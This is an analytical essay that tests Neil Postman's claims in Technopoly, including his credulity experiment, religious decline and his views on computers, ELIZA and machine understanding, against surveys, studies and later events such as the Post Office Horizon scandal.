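Postman does offer one experiment of his own, which opens his fourth chapter. In the morning, he asks a colleague whether they have read *The New York Times*. If they have not, he tells them about a fascinating article. He might say that researchers at the University of Minnesota have found that the best way to lose weight is to add chocolate éclairs to a normal diet three times a day, because they contain a nutrient called "encomial dyoxin". Or he might say that neurophysiologists at Johns Hopkins have followed more than 1,200 people for five years and discovered that jogging reduces intelligence.

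Postman reports that about two-thirds of his victims "will believe or at least not wholly disbelieve" him. He concludes that people in a Technopoly lack a coherent picture of the world that would make a fact seem impossible, so they believe "because there is no reason not to believe".

The experiment shows little more than that some educated people will not reject an absurd claim when a colleague attributes it to a university. Postman does not say how many people he tried it on. He counts "Really? Is that possible?" as a success, although it may only be politeness. He never tells anyone the éclair story without attributing it to a university, so he cannot separate faith in science from trust in him. He concludes that something has changed, but he has no results from an earlier period to compare. He also quotes George Bernard Shaw's remark that the average modern person is about as credulous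 as the average medieval one, which would mean that credulity had not increased.

Postman's colleagues believed his claims most often when he attributed them to Minnesota or Johns Hopkins, while Stanford and MIT gave "only fair results". This counts against him, because the university's name should have made little difference if people had no basis for doubt. His colleagues were apparently using some judgment, even if it was poor.

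Postman calls all this a "comic excursion" and says that readers do not need it as evidence. It still deserves criticism because he is so strict with other people's experiments. The psychologist Stanley Milgram found that about 65 per cent of his subjects obeyed orders to give a stranger what they thought were dangerous electric shocks. Postman objects that such findings apply "only to people in laboratories under the conditions Milgram arranged". By the same rule, Postman's own findings apply only to the people he approached, under the conditions he arranged.

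He was careless with figures in conversation, too. He told Clark that American doctors prescribed six times as many antibiotics as European doctors, perhaps confusing the book's figures for antibiotics and heart bypass operations.

### Social research as storytelling

The ninth chapter of *Technopoly* contains a possible defence against the demand for better evidence. In it, Postman criticises what he calls scientism, the beliefs that the methods of natural science can explain human behaviour, that they yield principles for organising society, and that faith in science can give life meaning and moral direction. His example is President Reagan, who said he personally thought abortion wrong but would leave it to science to decide when a fetus enters life. Postman replies that science can establish when a heart begins to beat but gives no one special authority to decide what counts as a person.

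Postman's argument rests on a distinction from the philosopher Michael Oakeshott between processes and practices. A blink is a process, with physical causes that a scientist can discover, while a wink is a practice, which can be understood only by knowing what the winker meant. Natural science looks for laws that govern processes. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Postman says that a scientific theory must allow for experiments that could prove it false. Theories about human life rarely allow for them, so he considers Freud, Marx and Milgram storytellers, closer to novelists than to physicists. Readers judge their work by its language, the depth of its explanations and the relevance of its examples.

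If *Technopoly* is a story in this sense, a critic who asks for a control group has misunderstood what kind of book it is. This defence works for much of the book, since no survey could refute its advice to keep some distance from one's tools. But Postman also distinguishes between storytellers. D. H. Lawrence could write whatever he imagined about a woman's sexual life, while Alfred Kinsey, who interviewed thousands of women, had to work with what they told him. Postman calls Kinsey's kind of story a documentary. In *Technopoly*, Postman also makes factual claims about what happened to the Ihalmiut and what Americans no longer believe, so the book is a documentary too, and other people can check those claims.

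He also complains that social research only rediscovers common knowledge. In 1990, for instance, the *Times* reported that children who are inept at social relations tend to be unpopular. But how obvious a finding sounds is a poor guide to whether it is true. In a 1949 review of a huge wartime study of American soldiers, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld listed several supposed findings that sounded like common sense, such as that country boys were in better spirits in the army than city boys. He then revealed that the researchers had found the opposite in every case. Postman says that just about everyone already knew what Milgram discovered about obedience, but he adds that the psychiatrists Milgram consulted had predicted far less obedience.

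His most serious example is school segregation. In a Technopoly, he writes, nobody can simply argue that segregation is immoral; the courts want test results showing that it harms black children. The Supreme Court did cite psychological research when it ruled against segregated schools in 1954, although historians dispute how much the research influenced the justices. But the Court had upheld segregation in 1896, fourteen years before Postman's date for the beginning of Technopoly, when moral arguments supposedly still carried weight. Black Americans argued throughout that segregation was immoral, but for more than half a century this was not enough to end it.

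### Has religion disappeared?

Postman says that under Technopoly the traditional thought-world "disappears". He also says that "undeniably" fewer and fewer people are bound by religious traditions in any serious way, a claim that is easier to check. He proposes no test of either claim, and reviewers in 1992 did not have the thirty years of later surveys that now make a rough test possible.

According to the Pew Research Center, about 90 per cent of American adults called themselves Christians in the early 1990s. In Pew's 2023–24 survey, 62 per cent did, and 29 per cent had no religious affiliation. Postman was right about the direction, but "disappears" is much too strong. In the same survey, 83 per cent said they believed in God or a universal spirit, and 44 per cent said they prayed every day. The Christian share had also been fairly stable since about 2019. The figures do not show that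 technology caused the decline. The sociologists Michael Hout and Claude Fischer argued in 2002 that many Americans had stopped naming a religion because they disliked the politics of the religious right.

Europe is a bigger problem for Postman, since he thought the United States was the only Technopoly. If Technopoly drives out religion, Americans should be less religious than Europeans. Pew surveyed fifteen Western European countries in 2017 and found that 71 per cent of adults called themselves Christians but 22 per cent went to church at least once a month. In the United States in 2023–24, 33 per cent of all adults attended religious services that often. By several of Pew's measures, Americans with no religious affiliation were about as religious as Christians in Britain, France and Germany.

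Postman could answer that he predicted a change in what words like "religion" mean, not empty churches. If so, a survey misses the change because it counts people who still use the word. He gave Clark an example involving the word "community." A young man at a conference had described a patient dying of cancer who took comfort in messages from friends all over the country, and had called this a case of computers creating community. Postman asked whether the patient had nobody nearby to hold his hand. He accepted that words have to change as life does, but thought it dangerous when people don't notice.

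This is a good answer, and it explains why attendance figures alone cannot refute him. But he then has to show what religion used to mean to ordinary believers and how that meaning has changed, and he mostly just asserts this. Surveys that ask what people use their religion for offer slightly better evidence. In 2014 Pew asked Americans where they mainly looked for guidance on right and wrong. Practical experience and common sense were chosen by 45 per cent, religion by 33 per cent and science by 9 per cent. The share choosing science had risen from 5 per cent in 2007, the direction Postman would have expected, but it was still small for a country that he thought had been a Technopoly since 1910.

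## Postman's claims about computers and AI, compared with what happened

When *Technopoly* came out, fewer than one American household in four had a computer, and few people outside physics laboratories had heard of the World Wide Web. Postman knew that his judgments might become outdated. He would not go as far as the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who thought computers were ingenious devices for unimportant work, and added that Weizenbaum's view might one day be "in need of amendment". He also qualified his low opinion of computers as a means of communication with the words "for the moment". But he claimed without qualification that computers are useless against the most serious problems and that no machine can understand or feel.

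### Checkbooks and recipes

Postman granted that computers had made armies, airlines, banks and tax collectors more powerful, and that physicists could no longer do without them. He asked what computers had done for steelworkers, bricklayers, dentists and garage mechanics. Enthusiasts offered such people a neater checkbook, a better record of their recipes and more logical shopping lists. Meanwhile, he thought, they got junk mail, lost much of their privacy and had to live with decisions that mystified them.

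Postman badly underestimated the benefits. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, classified a large sample of messages to the company's chatbot. About a tenth asked for tutoring or teaching, and about 1 per cent concerned recipes. The figures don't measure whether the answers helped. There is better evidence of a benefit from Kenya, where people began sending money by mobile phone in 2007 through a service called M-Pesa. Many of them had no bank account. The economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in 2016 that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households, 2 per cent of the country's total, out of poverty.

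Postman was right about the harms, though he repeated the mistake he found in Thamus, of seeing only harms. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accused General Motors of recording where its customers drove, sometimes every three seconds, and selling the data without their informed consent. Insurers used such data to set premiums, so a driver could pay more without knowing why.

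He also thought that computers moved information around without doing much for "substantive communication", but he allowed that they might become a new kind of book, as J. David Bolter, a scholar of electronic writing, had suggested. Kaplan (1995), in *Politexts, Hypertexts, and Other Cultural Formations in the Late Age of Print*, replied to Postman in that form. Her essay began as a keynote address in London in September 1994, and she turned it into a hypertext of about 35 sections joined by 180 links. It was a small example of what Postman thought computers did not yet offer, because readers could click through to long passages from the writers she disagreed with and check his words before accepting her account of them.

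In *Stakes*, one of those sections, Kaplan compares Postman with Myron Tuman, another pessimist about electronic writing. Tuman thought that networked computers would make the classroom more like a conversation and draw students away from the self-contained text. Postman feared that they would favour private learning and solitary problem-solving, and so end a four-hundred-year truce between print and speech. Kaplan argues that the two men drew opposite conclusions from the same technology because they based their forecasts on their cultural ideals, as did the optimists Bolter and Richard Lanham. She adds that all four ignored the social side of the matter.

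Later events favour Kaplan's view. A pupil can use the same laptop to work alone with a chatbot, which fits Postman's fear, or to argue with classmates in a group chat, which fits Tuman's. How pupils use it depends a good deal on the teacher.

### "Useless" against serious problems

Postman calls computers "useless" because he thinks they cannot solve our most serious problems. He argues that computers supply calculation and fast access to information, but that problems such as nuclear catastrophe, starvation, broken families, mistreated children, crime and failing schools do not come from a lack of information.

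Postman's premise that these problems do not arise from inadequate information is wrong about at least two of them, nuclear war and starvation. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, after sunlight reflecting off high clouds fooled its satellites. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. If he had believed the report, it might well have started a nuclear war. Postman could not have used the story, which became widely known only in the late 1990s, but he would surely have admired an officer who refused to take a computer's word. The economist Amartya Sen wrote in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that at the peak of China's famine of 1958–61 the authorities believed they had 100 million more tonnes of grain than they did, because local officials had sent in false reports.

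Even so, Postman's point holds for much of his list. Sen himself argued that famines often strike where there is enough food, because the poor cannot afford to buy it, and more data would not stop a parent from being violent. But the list leaves out disease, where doctors often lack information. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, published in 2025, radiologists who used AI to help read mammograms found 29 per cent more cancers than those who read them in the usual way.

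Medicine also provides some of the best recent evidence for another of Postman's worries, that people lose skills when they hand work to computers. He cited an aviation official who feared that automation had left pilots less able to respond creatively in an emergency, and wrote that doctors who rely entirely on machinery become worse at diagnosis by observation. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths in the bowel. In the examinations these doctors still did without AI, the share in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28 to 22 per cent. This is the effect Postman predicted, but the study compared periods before and after AI was introduced, so something else may have contributed to the fall.

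### ELIZA and understanding

In the 1960s Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that turned a user's statements into questions, like a therapist who mostly repeats what the patient has said. Postman was wrong to write that it showed "how easy it was to meet Turing's test for intelligence". In the test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. ELIZA's users were not trying to work out whether it was a machine. When Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the test in 2025, judges took ELIZA for the human in only 23 per cent of its conversations. The same judges picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model told to play a particular sort of person, more often than they picked the real people.

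Postman adds that Weizenbaum had "in effect, created a Turing machine". A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. Turing described it in a different paper, from 1936, to define what can be computed, which has nothing to do with passing for human.

These slips do little to weaken Postman's argument, because he uses ELIZA mainly as evidence about people. The journalist Matt Pearce retells the best-known story about ELIZA in a 2026 essay, which (Roughly) Daily's *The clearest way to see through a culture* excerpts. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build the program over several months. After a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room so she could have some privacy.

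Postman thought that computer scientists were similarly confused. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had said that even a thermostat could be said to have beliefs. When the philosopher John Searle asked what beliefs his thermostat had, McCarthy listed three: that it was too hot, too cold and just right. Postman took McCarthy to mean that belief is nothing more than behaviour, and saw this as a step towards thinking that machines are human beings. McCarthy's claim in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) was narrower. He argued that it is legitimate to speak of a machine's beliefs when doing so helps people to understand or predict it, and that this is most useful when they do not fully know how it works.

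Postman held that a machine can simulate human mental life "in some limited respects" but can never duplicate it. His claim that simulation is limited is about ability, and it no longer holds. AI can now solve major problems in mathematics, as even mathematicians who criticise the AI companies accept. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues gave an OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a leading expert up to a day. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of less than three dollars. The researchers at first marked several of its correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained mistakes.

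If a student had done this, an examiner would say that the student understood physics. Postman would not say the same of a machine, because he defines meaning to include "feelings, experiences, and sensations" that people may be unable to put into symbols. On that definition, a machine without feelings cannot grasp meaning, however many theorems it proves. But this conclusion depends mostly on the definition, since it is not clear what sensation a person needs to follow a calculation.

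Whether machines could have feelings is a separate question, which results in mathematics do not answer. Searle held that running a program is never enough for a mind, just as a computer simulation of a storm does not make anyone wet. Other philosophers think that the right organisation would be enough, whatever the material. One of them, David Chalmers, estimated the chance that the language models of 2023 were conscious at under 10 per cent, and the chance that their successors would be conscious within a decade at 20 per cent or more. Postman calls it a "plain fact" that machines will "never" have feelings, but he offers little argument beyond asserting that mind is biological, which is the point in dispute.

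His next chapter makes his position harder to defend. Following the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's critique of IQ tests, he writes that "intelligence" is only a word for various abilities that people approve of, and that psychologists are wrong to treat it as a thing like the liver. If so, there is no single thing called intelligence for machines to lack, and they have to be compared with people one ability at a time. The linguist Emily Bender makes a related complaint about the industry's vocabulary in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that people use the term "artificial intelligence" as though it referred to a coherent set of technologies, when it does not.

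### What mathematicians want from a proof

Mathematicians have also begun to argue about ends and means. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accepted that AI can now solve major problems but objected to companies using famous problems as benchmarks. They wrote that a solution is only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians really want. Tao had already said in the Simons Foundation's *AI Will Be Top of Mind at ICM, Math’s Biggest Conference* (2026) that mathematics has broader goals than those "that can be efficiently resolved by computers". Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, worries that company publicity, which journalists repeat uncritically, is distorting people's idea of what mathematics is for.

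This closely resembles Postman's complaint that Taylor's followers made efficiency an end in itself, though none of it comes from him. A company can count solved problems and try to raise the number, but nobody has a comparable number for how well people understand mathematics. Postman expected such objections to become invisible in a Technopoly. Here some of the most famous people in the field made theirs in public, and they could still use the word "understanding" to explain what they meant. A Fields medallist who says that a benchmark misses the point will get a hearing, but people with less prestige, such as a schoolteacher with the same complaint about test scores, may not.

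### "The computer has determined"

Postman's claim that people shift blame onto computers has held up best. He used Milgram's term "agentic shift" for transferring responsibility for an outcome to something more abstract, in this case a computer. As a university administrator, he was amazed at how obediently people accepted any explanation that began "The computer has determined", and he admitted to having used such explanations himself when pressed. He compared the people given these explanations to Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns what he is accused of or by whom.

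He thought everyday language encouraged this. When a program clogged about six thousand computers in November 1988, newspapers wrote of a "virus", "infection" and "quarantine", and Postman argued that such words relieve people of responsibility. A federal jury still held the program's author responsible, convicting Robert Morris, a graduate student, in January 1990.

A far worse example came from the British Post Office, which began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches around September 1999. ICL Pathway, a Fujitsu company, had developed the system. According to the public inquiry (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025), some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that software faults could produce losses that did not exist. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office told the postmaster who ran the branch to cover it. Between 2000 and 2013 it also prosecuted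 postmasters and their staff in England and Wales for theft, fraud and false accounting, using Horizon's figures as evidence that money was missing.

Until 2000, English prosecutors who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. After Parliament abolished that rule, courts presumed that a computer was reliable unless there was evidence to the contrary. A postmaster could not easily find such evidence, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of the faults.

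The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports about 1,000 wrongful prosecutions. Williams writes that courts wrongly convicted "many hundreds" of people, and that the Post Office held many thousands responsible for losses that were not real. Some went to prison or became bankrupt, and some families say the accusations drove a relative to suicide. In 2019, a High Court judge accepted the main contentions of 555 claimants about the system. In 2024, Parliament passed a law to quash most of the remaining convictions. In July 2026, Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* reported delays in reviewing about 100 further cases brought by the government's benefits department.

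Much of this matches Postman's description, including his phrase "impersonal accuser". But he expected the accused to submit, and the postmasters complained almost as soon as Horizon was in their branches. The deference to the computer came mainly from the courts. Williams found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the system could be wrong, while the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Postman's "agentic shift" does not clearly distinguish mistakenly believing a computer from using it to avoid responsibility. The scandal also took place in Britain, which he did not count as a Technopoly.

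Postman speculated that Adolf Eichmann might never have had to answer for his part in the Holocaust if he could have blamed computers for sending Jews to their deaths. The Horizon case suggests that computers delay accountability more than they prevent it, although some of the victims died before their names were cleared. Post Office executives eventually had to explain themselves at a public inquiry, which by law cannot decide whether anyone is guilty of a crime.

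Experiments can test whether people believe computers separately from whether they use them to avoid blame. In early 2026 Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, of the University of Pennsylvania, published a study in which 1,372 people were given puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Many could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to give some wrong answers. In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher than those without it when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback did not remove the effect. The results support Postman's claim that people readily defer to computers, but they do not show that people would shift blame to the machine, because nobody in the study had to take the blame for anything.

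### Postman's readers in the age of AI

Chatbots have brought Postman many new readers, most of them admirers. In *Neil Postman's 'Technopoly'*, Girdham, who writes about English teaching in Ireland, says that Postman "got everything right" about today's online technology before it existed. Girdham thinks that schools are rushing into AI as they once rushed into social media, and that even the industry's product names show the kind of habit Postman described, since ChatGPT does not chat and "Claude" is a cute name for a program. This praise is too generous. Girdham quotes mostly from the first half of the book, where Postman sets out his general principles, and so passes over the later chapter in which Postman calls computers useless.

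Pearce makes a more careful case. He calls the book a work of "technoconservatism", meaning that Postman wanted to preserve humanism, social cohesion and a shared sense of history. He notes that Postman wrote it before Google, Facebook and even Windows 95, and thinks that it "mostly holds up". He gives the most weight to Postman's point that societies had two centuries to adjust to print, and contrasts this with the three decades that brought the web, social media, short videos and chatbots. Horning, in an essay he reposted in reply to Pearce, calls Postman "wildly dismissive of computers". Both can be right, because Pearce is defending Postman's view of how societies absorb new media and Horning is describing Postman's opinion of computers.

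In *The (Neil) Postman Always Rings Twice*, Mishra and Heath (2024) rely less on Postman's record as a forecaster. They start from the disappointing history of educational technology, including the free online university courses that were supposed to transform teaching, and ask five questions in Postman's spirit about AI in schools. Who gains and who loses from a new tool is still worth asking, even if Postman got the answer wrong for computers.

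Smyth's *Smash The Technopoly!*, a rereading of Postman, appeared in December 2024 on After Babel, the newsletter of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose book *The Anxious Generation* blames smartphones and social media for harming children. Smyth reports that 81 per cent of his students at Fordham University over three years would erase smartphones and social media from history if they could, though he concedes that students who choose a course on the ethics of the internet are not typical. He adds that few people ever wished the washing machine had not been invented. He also applies Postman's point about language, noting that "the cloud" is a soft name for buildings that use a great deal of water and electricity.

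Smyth then argues that Haidt would still have a point even if phones turned out to be harmless, because society handed them to children without stopping to ask. This reasoning does not depend on the disputed research on teenagers' mental health, but it gives up the most persuasive reason for restricting phones. *The Price of Mass Amusement*, a follow-up by Trousdale, is mainly about Postman's earlier book on television. Trousdale extends the argument to AI, warning that people who let algorithms write for them "give up thinking" for themselves, but takes comfort from Postman's belief that asking about the dangers of a medium is enough to "break the spell".

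Smyth wrote that nobody with political power had seemed able even to consider stopping the spread of smartphones. Yet Australia's parliament had voted the month before to keep children under 16 off the main social media platforms, and the ban took effect in December 2025.
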